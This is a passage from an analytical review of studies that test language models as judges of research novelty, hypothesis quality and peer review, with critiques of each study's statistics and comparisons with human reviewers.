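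Most of the improvement came from the instructions. Agreement rose from 24.7% with a naive prompt to 71.5% with instructions modelled on good reviewing practice, such as independently checking the authors' account of earlier work and comparing each contribution with its closest precedent. Summarising the earlier papers in a fixed structure raised agreement to 76.0%, and adding a map of the field lowered it slightly.

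There are good reasons to discount the 75.3%. The team had derived the instructions from reviews of the same 182 submissions. GPT-4.1 also wrote the assessments, condensed the reviewers' comments into the reference text, and judged whether the two matched. Its assessments covered several aspects of novelty for every paper, so they could partly match reviewers who disagreed with one another, as Afzal and colleagues acknowledge.

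A small human check gave more modest results. Three PhD students compared the system's assessments with those of human reviewers. They preferred the system's 36% of the time and called 41% of the comparisons a tie.

The system's errors were also mostly lenient. It was more favourable than the reviewer in 16.3% of comparisons and less favourable in 3.0%. Between two human reviewers, the figures were 6.7% and 15.0%. A conference that used the system to screen submissions would mostly risk letting unoriginal work through.

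### Good reasons and poor scores

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that a model can give much the same reasons as reviewers and still reach the wrong verdict. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 research ideas taken from ICLR submissions of 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored the submissions for novelty and largely agreed on the scores. Seven models rated each idea from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"), using a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

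GPT-5 had the highest F1 score averaged over the five levels, at 17.2 out of 100, but picking a level at random would score about 18.5. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 of a level on average, while answering 3 every time would have been off by 0.86. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers considered not novel.

Yet GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Schopf and Färber had kept only the points that the supplied text supported, which made them easier for the model to find. But listing what is old and what is new doesn't determine how much the new part matters, so the models could make such lists without weighing the parts as reviewers did.

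Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, report far lower coverage of reviewers' points. They used 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing and gave models the passages in which each paper's authors described what was new in their work. GPT-4o's comments covered 23% of the reviewers' points and GPT-5's covered 16%. Coverage fell for 14 of 19 models when they were also given retrieved papers.

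The two coverage figures measure different things. Reviewers in Wu and colleagues' data could use the whole paper and their own knowledge, while the models saw only the authors' claims. The researchers also counted a point as covered only when its wording was close enough in an embedding comparison.

Some of their other measures are questionable for judging novelty assessments. Human reviewers scored below most models on "relevance" because that score is higher for comments that closely follow the authors' own claims. The "clarity" score includes a bonus for predictable text. Still, the fall in coverage suggests that retrieval can distract a model as well as inform it.

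### Testing a novelty measure without reviewers' scores

Reviewers' novelty scores may not measure novelty very well. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) examined scores from the same two years of ICLR that RINoBench uses. From papers on which reviewers agreed, they selected the 100 with the highest scores for technical novelty and the 100 with the lowest. In 93.5% of cases, the high-scoring papers were accepted and the low-scoring papers were rejected. Choosing extreme cases probably exaggerates the overlap, but the result suggests that reviewers' views of novelty and overall quality are hard to separate.

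RAG-Novelty has a language model rate a paper alongside a summary of retrieved work. On these papers, its ratings correlated strongly with the reviewers' (0.69), but the correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai replaced each summary with one retrieved for a different paper. The retrieved work had therefore contributed almost nothing to this agreement. The model was probably judging how good each paper sounded from its title and abstract.

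Liu and Zhai change the set of earlier papers and check whether a system's novelty score moves in the right direction, which avoids relying on reviewers. They base the changes on three axioms. A paper's novelty should fall as the earlier papers cover more of its content, rise as those papers become less relevant to it, and fall as they become more recent. For example, adding an exact copy of the paper to the set should lower its score.

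The table shows how often the scores from four systems moved in the right direction. A score that doesn't move counts as a failure. The first system uses embeddings to measure the distance to the most similar earlier paper. The second, NovaScore, splits a paper into separate claims and checks each one. The third is the novelty check from the AI Scientist, an automated research system.

| Change to the earlier papers | Embedding distance | NovaScore | AI Scientist check | RAG-Novelty |
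|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of its claims, reworded, across other papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Use later papers instead of the most recent earlier ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

The simple embedding measure, which uses no language-model judge, did best in every row. It finds copies well but is much weaker when the overlap is in scattered ideas. No system passed the last test reliably, although later work often absorbs a paper's contribution.

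OpenNovelty gives no single score, so Liu and Zhai tested whether it could attribute a lack of novelty to the text they had planted. On 100 papers, it caught every exact copy, 96% to 100% of the paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered controls. This is good evidence that careful claim-by-claim comparison can work when the precedent is in the collection.

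Real precedents are harder to recognise than planted ones. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work lowered the novelty score in only 25% of cases for the embedding measure and 24% for NovaScore. When NovaScore's score changed, it rose as often as it fell. The named work was typically the eighth closest paper in the collection, so a search would often have found it. The hard part was recognising what it had in common with the new paper. The test did not include OpenNovelty.

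### No precedent and no reason to ask

Even a perfect search could not settle whether GPT-5.5's shogi question was worth asking. If nobody had published an answer, the search would correctly find no precedent, but that would not show that the answer would interest anyone beyond a few people building shogi programs. The authors' question about training language models could affect far more work, even if a search found several closely related papers.

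Narrow questions are usually new because there are so many of them. If a field has 50 methods, 40 datasets and 25 test conditions, there are 50,000 questions of the form "How well does this method work on this dataset under this condition?" Most have no published answer, often because nobody thought the answer would be worth the effort. A model can produce thousands of new questions by filling in the blanks. A few may matter, for instance if a hospital relies on one of those methods under exactly that condition, but searching for earlier answers doesn't identify which ones.

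Work that has a precedent can still be valuable. Repeating a doubtful experiment with a much larger sample is unoriginal, but it may be more useful than a new experiment. Zhang and colleagues warn that a paper may still have merit if their system refutes one of its claims, and that a claim the search doesn't refute isn't necessarily novel or important.

A paper can also be original because of how it connects known findings. For example, it might show that one mechanism explains three known findings from separate fields. A system that checks claims one at a time could find a precedent for each finding and mark the paper as unoriginal, unless it also checked whether the connection between them was new.

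## Research ideas rated by working scientists

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses based on recent preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review), then asked the scientists who wrote those preprints to rate the hypotheses. Someone who has just written a paper is well placed to say whether a follow-up idea is worth pursuing. The study was also far larger than earlier comparisons of scientists with model judges.

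### Five hypotheses per author

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the background, the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. In one example, the background is that lenders often see higher repayment when they hold a group of poor borrowers jointly responsible for each loan than when they lend to individuals. The puzzle is why, and the human authors hypothesize that group members monitor and pressure one another.

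Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the background and the puzzle alone. Each author received five of these, selected to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility of testing and probability of being true. Authors also said how likely they would be to study each one. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output and citations, but a scientist's opinion of AI could have affected both whether they replied and how they rated the hypotheses.

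The survey defined novelty relative to the supplied background, not to everything ever published. Authors had to correctly answer a practice question asking which explanation for weak science results in city schools was more novel. The correct answer was that city life trains the brain to respond fast at the expense of slow reasoning. The background had already mentioned the other option, large classes. A high novelty rating therefore means that an idea surprised an expert who had read the background, but nobody checked whether earlier papers had proposed it.

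### Scores bunched above the middle

Three off-the-shelf models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research (which searches the web), rated the same hypotheses with the same rubric. No model's ratings correlated with the authors' above 0.35 on any quality, though Deep Research's came closest. Adding the author's own hypotheses to the prompt helped a little in most cases, but not significantly for Deep Research.

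The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Instructing them to give clearly poor ideas a 1 and clearly excellent ideas a 9 raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points. Avoiding the ends of a scale is called central tendency, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found it in model judges. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes one judge that tended to give a 4. In most of the judges tested there, reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores did little to change the overall scoring pattern. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the scores models gave to summaries were highly sensitive to the range of numbers allowed.

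Bunching lowers a correlation when scores are rounded, but not by itself, since correlation ignores how widely scores are spread. Suppose a judge could distinguish five hypotheses worth 6.6, 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4. If it must answer in whole numbers, it gives all five a 7 and their ranking is lost.

This explains some strange results in the next test, which used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same author had rated differently. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. Under "Separate scores", the judge scored each hypothesis alone and the researchers compared the scores. Under "Direct choice", the judge saw both and picked one. The last two rows show trained judges, each tested only in its own field.

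| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct choice | 53 | 58 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct choice | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct choice | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Trained judge, biology | Separate scores | 69 | 62 | 67 |
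| Trained judge, social science | Separate scores | 64 | 62 | 67 |

Ties probably explain why Gemini's accuracy on novelty was only 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The authors' ratings contained no ties, so a judge was always wrong when it gave both hypotheses the same score. If Gemini tied on 43% of pairs and was right on 53% of the others, its accuracy would be 30%. Breaking those ties at random would raise it to about 52%.

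All three judges beat guessing when they had to choose between two hypotheses, which rules out ties. But their choices changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better. Three leading reward models, which score each text separately, were only 47% to 51% accurate on novelty. Measures based on shared word sequences or perplexity also stayed near chance. Perplexities from four small models correlated strongly with each other (0.84 to 0.94), but their average had little or no relation to the authors' novelty ratings.

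Raters agree more easily when ideas differ more. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, report that a judge's novelty scores, based on relevant literature, matched human annotations about as well as people matched one another. The set included standard solutions to research problems and solutions borrowed from distant fields, such as a method for locating earthquakes applied to brain signals. The judge gave Claude's solutions an average score of 1.28 without such borrowing and 5.54 with it. In Bao and colleagues' study, authors compared five hypotheses that models had all written for the same puzzle, which probably left subtler differences to judge.

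### A judge trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues built their trained judge from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. It gives each hypothesis separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Like LitBench's judges, it learned to score the preferred item in each pair higher. Each of its pairs consisted of two hypotheses that the same author had rated differently.

The new element is a margin, which requires the judge's scores to be far apart when the author's two ratings were far apart. With the margin at full weight, the penalty for a pair is ln(1 + e^(m − d)), where m is the gap between the author's ratings and d is how much higher the judge scores the hypothesis the author preferred. If the judge scores that hypothesis 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.31 when the author's ratings differed by 1 point and 3.05 when they differed by 5. Training therefore adjusts the judge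 most on pairs where the author saw a large difference. The researchers used at most four pairs per author, because training on every possible pair gave about 90% accuracy on the training data but less than 60% on new pairs.

On novelty, the judges trained for single fields reached 69% in biology, 67% in medicine, 64% in social science and 60% in chemistry. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two peer reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time, based on reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. They conclude that the trained judge matches the consistency of human reviewers.

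The two figures measure different things. The reviewers assessed complete papers, mostly in computing, and the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers. A lenient reviewer on one paper and a harsh one on the other can reverse the papers' order, which lowers agreement. In the survey, one author rated both hypotheses, so leniency cancels out. Exceeding 61% is therefore easier for the trained judge than for another reviewer, and doing so doesn't show that the judge matches a second scientist rating the same hypotheses.

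The trained judge's lead over off-the-shelf models is also smaller than it first appears. A version trained on all fields together reached 62% to 63% on novelty, while Deep Research got 61% by direct choice. The trained judge also had the advantage of seeing the author's own hypotheses in its prompt, which the direct-choice prompt did not include.

### Shared standards and personal taste

Only one author rated each hypothesis, so nobody can calculate how closely two scientists would have agreed, which makes the correlation of 0.35 harder to interpret. If scientists agree with one another about as well as the peer reviewers did, the formula linking pairwise accuracy to correlation gives a correlation of about 0.34 between two scientists. A perfect judge of their shared view would then correlate at 0.58 with one scientist and agree with that scientist on about 70% of pairs. By this estimate,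 noise in the scientists' ratings explains a good part of the low correlations, but the best off-the-shelf judge still falls well short of a perfect one.

Scientists may agree less about untested hypotheses than about finished papers. If two scientists' ratings correlated at only 0.15, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at 0.39 with either scientist's, so 0.35 would be close to the maximum. The correlations also pool ratings from authors who differ in how generously they score, which a judge can't know, so they understate how well the judge ranks one author's five hypotheses.

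The trained judge's success shows that the ratings are not just noise, because no judge can learn to predict random errors in new ratings. Some pattern must connect the hypotheses, the authors and the scores, and the off-the-shelf judges missed much of it. That pattern could be a standard that most biologists share, the fashion of a subfield, or one person's preferences.

Personal preference clearly plays some part. Bao and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar each machine hypothesis was to the author's own. For a 0.2 increase in similarity, authors rated a hypothesis about 0.7 points more probable, 0.5 points more feasible and 0.6 points less novel. Their willingness to study it also rose by about 0.26 points, even after the researchers controlled for those three ratings.

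The researchers call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, but this seems to depend on the units. Their coefficient of 1.28 describes a move across the whole similarity scale, from 0 to 1, so a 0.2 increase in similarity adds about 0.26 to willingness to adopt. One extra point for probability adds more, 0.31, while an extra point for novelty adds only 0.12. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt the hypotheses but did not rate their quality differently, so willingness to adopt is a particularly poor substitute for a quality score.

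Favouring similar ideas can be reasonable, since an author may have good evidence for a hypothesis and recognise that a similar one is likely to be true. The effect on novelty ratings is more of a problem, because a model that independently arrived at the author's hypothesis could lose points for originality because the author had already thought of it. A judge that sees the author's hypotheses could learn this pattern and predict the rating by checking for resemblance, which would be a poor measure of how original the idea is to anyone else.

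The 69% accuracy in biology helps show, but does not settle, whether the judge learned standards that biologists share or something about individual authors. If biologists agreed with one another at only 0.15, a perfect judge of their shared view would be right on about 63% of pairs. To do better, a judge would have to know something about the individual author or be tested on easier pairs, and removing ties does make the set somewhat easier. If biologists agree more closely than 0.15, the judge may have learned mostly shared standards.

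A second rating of each hypothesis, by another scientist in the same subfield, would help show whether the trained judge has learned something general. It would have done so if it predicted the second scientist's preferences nearly as well without seeing that person's work. Another useful test would replace the author's hypotheses in the prompt with someone else's and measure how much accuracy falls.

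But even if all biologists shared a standard, they could be wrong about which hypotheses are true. Nobody tested the survey's hypotheses, so the accuracy of its probability ratings is unknown.

### Expert reviews of untested ideas

An earlier project collected ideas for language-model research and followed some of them from proposal to experiment. In the first stage, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote one idea on a topic such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

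The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. Overall scores were about the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas were probably not the participants' best, since 37 of the 49 people came up with theirs on the spot. Models have also improved a lot since 2024, so the comparison between AI and human ideas is now mainly of historical interest, but the project's evidence about reviewing is still useful.

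Reviewers agreed poorly on the ideas. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers in half, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 66.0% for complete papers at one machine-learning conference and 71.9% at another. The two experts in RQ-Bench also agreed poorly when they judged research questions.

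Five model judges scored between 43.3% and 53.3% against the reviewers' averages. All five percentages are consistent with a test of 60 ideas. If the test was that size, the best judge trailed the human figure by fewer than two ideas. The test can't establish that experts were better judges than the models, but it suggests that neither group could reliably sort these proposals by a standard other experts would share.

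The researchers had earlier tested those judges on conference submissions rewritten as proposals. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing proposals in pairs, picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. Its accuracy was much lower on ideas that nobody had yet tried.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes the second stage, in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea, randomly assigned from the topics they preferred. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether the idea came from a person or a model. The table compares average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

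| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas ended up slightly below the human ones, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, that final difference could be due to chance.

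Within each group, scores given before the experiments barely predicted scores given afterwards. For the overall rating, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. The samples are too small to rule out a modest positive relationship, and noise in both sets of reviews would make any relationship look weaker.

Noise should affect both groups alike, so it can't easily explain why the AI ideas fell so much further. Luck in the selection may have contributed. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the full study. Some had probably received generous reviews the first time and would have scored closer to the average in any new review. That might account for half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

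Most of the remaining change seems to come from reviewers seeing the completed experiments. Beforehand, they had to imagine the results, and one wrote of an AI idea that "this is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, they could see whether a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison.

An attractive plan can raise an idea's score. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and an early reviewer thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced those people with a model judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for it. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way. But leaving those six out did not change the main result, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part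 of it.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since poor results don't make a method less new. Reviewers may have recognised more precedents once they could read the full method and code. They may also have let disappointment with the results affect their novelty scores. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but either is a reason to distrust a novelty score given to a short proposal.

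These results make expert ratings of untested ideas a weak standard for evaluating model judges. A judge that reproduced the early reviews perfectly would have preferred the AI ideas by 0.8 to 1.2 points, but that advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas. Averaging ratings from more reviewers would not have fixed this, because the ratings were off in the same direction for many ideas. The early ratings do measure which proposals experts find new and exciting on paper. That may be enough for choosing which ideas to discuss, but it is a poor basis for deciding which experiments to fund.

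### Predicting results instead of reviews

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a judge on experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the right answer. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

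Experts found the task very hard. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The difference is seven pairs, which is weak evidence that the system was better. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

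Wen and colleagues also report that off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing, which is misleading. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right method both times. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25% under this rule, so GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% before training reflects some ability, though training still made a large difference.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar gain with a much smaller model. After training on public leaderboards, the model correctly predicted which of two methods scored better in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But leaderboard entries often come from different papers, so a method may score higher because its developers used more computing power or a stronger base model. Wen and colleagues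 reduced this problem by comparing methods only within a paper.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. In 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, the system was right 21 times (63.6%). With so few comparisons, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

Persuasive writing sways benchmark results less easily than it sways reviewers, but benchmarks measure only one kind of quality. A small adjustment that gains a point on three benchmarks ranks above a new approach that starts out slightly behind, even if the new approach would go further with a few years of work. Journal and citation records reflect more than benchmark scores, and other researchers have trained judges on those records instead.

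## Peer review of complete papers

Reviewers agree only weakly about finished papers, though usually more than Si and colleagues' reviewers agreed about untested ideas. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured this agreement by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In the 2014 experiment, one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). In the 2021 experiment, 23% of decisions may have depended purely on which reviewers a paper got, according to a figure cited in *PRISM*.

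These results are closer than they look, because the 57% is a share of accepted papers and the 23% is a share of all submissions. If both committees accept 25 of every 100 papers and disagree about 23, each accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, which is nearly half of its 25. Committees that chose at random would disagree about 37 or 38, so the second experiment's kappa is roughly 0.39.

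Individual reviewers agree even less. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing and found an average kappa of about 0.17. Committees do better partly because they combine several opinions. If we treat 0.17 as the correlation between two reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel of three a reliability of 0.38. This is close to 0.39 partly by luck, since journals and conferences work differently and committees also discuss the papers. Accept-or-reject decisions are still a noisy reference standard for a model judge.

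### A model as one more reviewer

The Agentic Reviewer, a free tool from Andrew Ng's group at Stanford University, looks up related work and then writes a review of a paper. Its scores correlated with a single human reviewer's at 0.42, while two human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.41.

This is only as good as a single human reviewer. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41, a perfect judge of their shared view would correlate with either of them at √0.41, or 0.64. That judge would agree with one reviewer on which of two random papers is better about 72% of the time. A judge with a correlation of 0.42 would agree about 64% of the time.

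The tool's correlation with the reviewers' shared view is about 0.66 (0.42 divided by 0.64). One human's is 0.64, and the average of three humans would reach 0.82. Adding the tool as a fourth reviewer would raise this to about 0.86 if its errors were independent of theirs. Extra copies of the tool would share its mistakes, and using several different models might not help much either. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of automated reviewing, reports that AI reviews overlap much more with one another than human reviews do.

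### Better reviews than paid experts

Two studies posted on 22 October 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about newer models. The more favourable one, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews, for a total of 134 reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality, so the AI was compared with much better reviews than the average unpaid reviewer writes.

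Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one it had the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and in the other it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, both overall and on whichever of seven criteria applied to the paper. Dolan (2026) lists the criteria in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*:

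- theory and idea
- methods
- weaknesses
- framing
- communication
- figures and tables
- sources

GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice depended on the order. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs on every criterion.

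Such a lopsided result is a little suspicious. If GPT-5.5 were judging each review on its merits, we'd expect the best human reviewers to win occasionally. It may have been responding to something that nearly all the AI reviews shared, such as AI style or exhaustive coverage. To test for style, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews also kept it when the two reviews were of similar length. But these checks can't rule out that Claude and GPT-5.5 share criteria for what a good review should contain.

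Three former journal editors each compared ten random pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. With so few judgments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, but even 70% would be a clear preference. However, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could assess whether a criticism sounded important but not whether it was right.

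A separate audit partly fills this gap by comparing the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. It found that 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims (5.5%) were incorrect in the AI reviews written without web search, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews.

In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays other researchers' objections that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model had written the criteria, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The second objection seems overstated, since Dolan describes the criteria as rapidPeer's own review areas and says the model only decided which ones applied to each paper. The third is more serious because someone outside a field may not notice that a review has missed the central problem.

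Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another comparison, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. *Is AI review better than human review?*, by the biologist Heng Li (2026), describes a study in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

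### Published articles sent back for revision

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models each review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%.

These figures imply that the other two models averaged 92.5%. So three of the four models recommended major changes to nearly every article, while the fourth judged most of them satisfactory. An editor's impression of an article would depend heavily on which model they used.

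It is less clear whether the three harsh models were wrong. Good journals often ask for major revisions before they accept a paper, and new human reviewers might also have found plenty to object to. In a 1982 experiment, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles, with invented authors and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. The obscure institutions may have counted against the articles, but the result shows that publication doesn't guarantee a good review the second time.

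Hamroun's sample also can't show whether the models could tell good papers from bad ones, because that would take a matching set of rejected papers. A model that recommended major revision for 60% of published papers and 95% of rejected ones would be harsh but useful for selection, while one that recommended it every time would be useless for selection, even if its comments were sensible.

### Finding planted flaws

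Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, and the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. Human reviewers miss most planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of automated research, cites two older experiments. Reviewers found about a third of ten errors in one and an average of 2.6 out of nine in the other. The top score of 60.5% looks respectable by comparison, but the papers and errors were different, so we can't conclude that the better models beat people.

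Using several models together can catch more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which also add up when several systems' complaints are combined.

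False alarms were a serious problem in a 2025 test described in the survey of automated reviewing. The test used 91 author-confirmed errors in 83 published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most about one in sixteen of the errors a model reported matched a confirmed one. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had confirmed. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

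In *PRISM*, the automated reviewer Reviewer2 found an average of 64% of a paper's critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. But the researchers compiled the list of each paper's flaws from human and AI reviews, using another model to remove invalid criticisms. A system that made many plausible criticisms could therefore add flaws to the list and then get credit for finding them.

Finding a flaw also matters little to an editor if it doesn't affect the verdict. The survey reports that automated reviewers' scores did not change significantly more after edits that damaged a paper's soundness than after superficial ones. Better-designed systems may avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) describes a system that studies the manuscript in detail before writing a review, and reports that it detected inserted contradictions at a high rate and agreed strongly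 with human scores.

### Helping authors and choosing papers

The two October studies set the models different tasks:

| | King and Worthington | Hamroun |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 124 unpublished drafts | 200 articles in leading journals |
| Main purpose of the review | Help the author improve the draft | Recommend a decision |
| Compared with | A paid expert's review of the same draft | The journal's decision to publish |
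| Main result | GPT-5.5 and former editors preferred the AI reviews | Models mostly asked for major revision or rejection, at very different rates |

Both results can be true because a review can help an author without helping an editor. If a model finds eight real, fixable problems in every paper, every author benefits, but the reviews don't help an editor choose two papers from twenty submissions. Choosing requires applying the same standard to every paper and judging how much each fault matters.

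King and Worthington's experiment couldn't have detected this weakness, because the judges always compared two reviews of the same paper. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers were also not supposed to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal. King and Worthington do not claim to have tested editorial decisions, and Turner concludes that an accountable editor should still make those decisions.

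The results on errors are also compatible, because King and Worthington measured how often a review's claims were wrong, while Hamroun measured how often a review mentioned one particular flaw. A review that made ten correct criticisms but missed a fatal mistake would do well on the first measure and fail the second. The studies also used different models, prompts and fields, which could explain some of the conflict.

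*PRISM* gives more direct evidence that AI criticism may not reflect a paper's merit. It compares five automated reviewers with human reviewers on 600 conference papers. Human reviewers reported significantly more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, and their reviews of the two groups also differed on several other measures. Only one automated system's reviews differed significantly between the groups, and on only one measure. The comparison favours people, because the committees had read the human reviews before deciding which papers to accept. The systems also predate the models in the October studies. Still, reviews that look much the same for accepted and rejected papers would be little use for choosing between them.

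Criticism also helps fix some faults more than others. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a study of automated revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted reviewers' objections to 500 rejected ICLR papers. Problems of execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, accounted for 48% of the rejections, problems with the idea itself for 35%, and both for the remaining 17%. An automated system that revised papers in response to AI reviews could often fix problems of execution, but it rarely changed verdicts on novelty or importance.

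### Telling good papers from the best

Numerical scores from newer models somewhat predict which papers a conference will accept. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 on similar topics. A third were rejected, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were "oral" papers, the roughly 4% of accepted papers chosen for talks. Each model reviewed every paper once, without web search. The table gives median scores.

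| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
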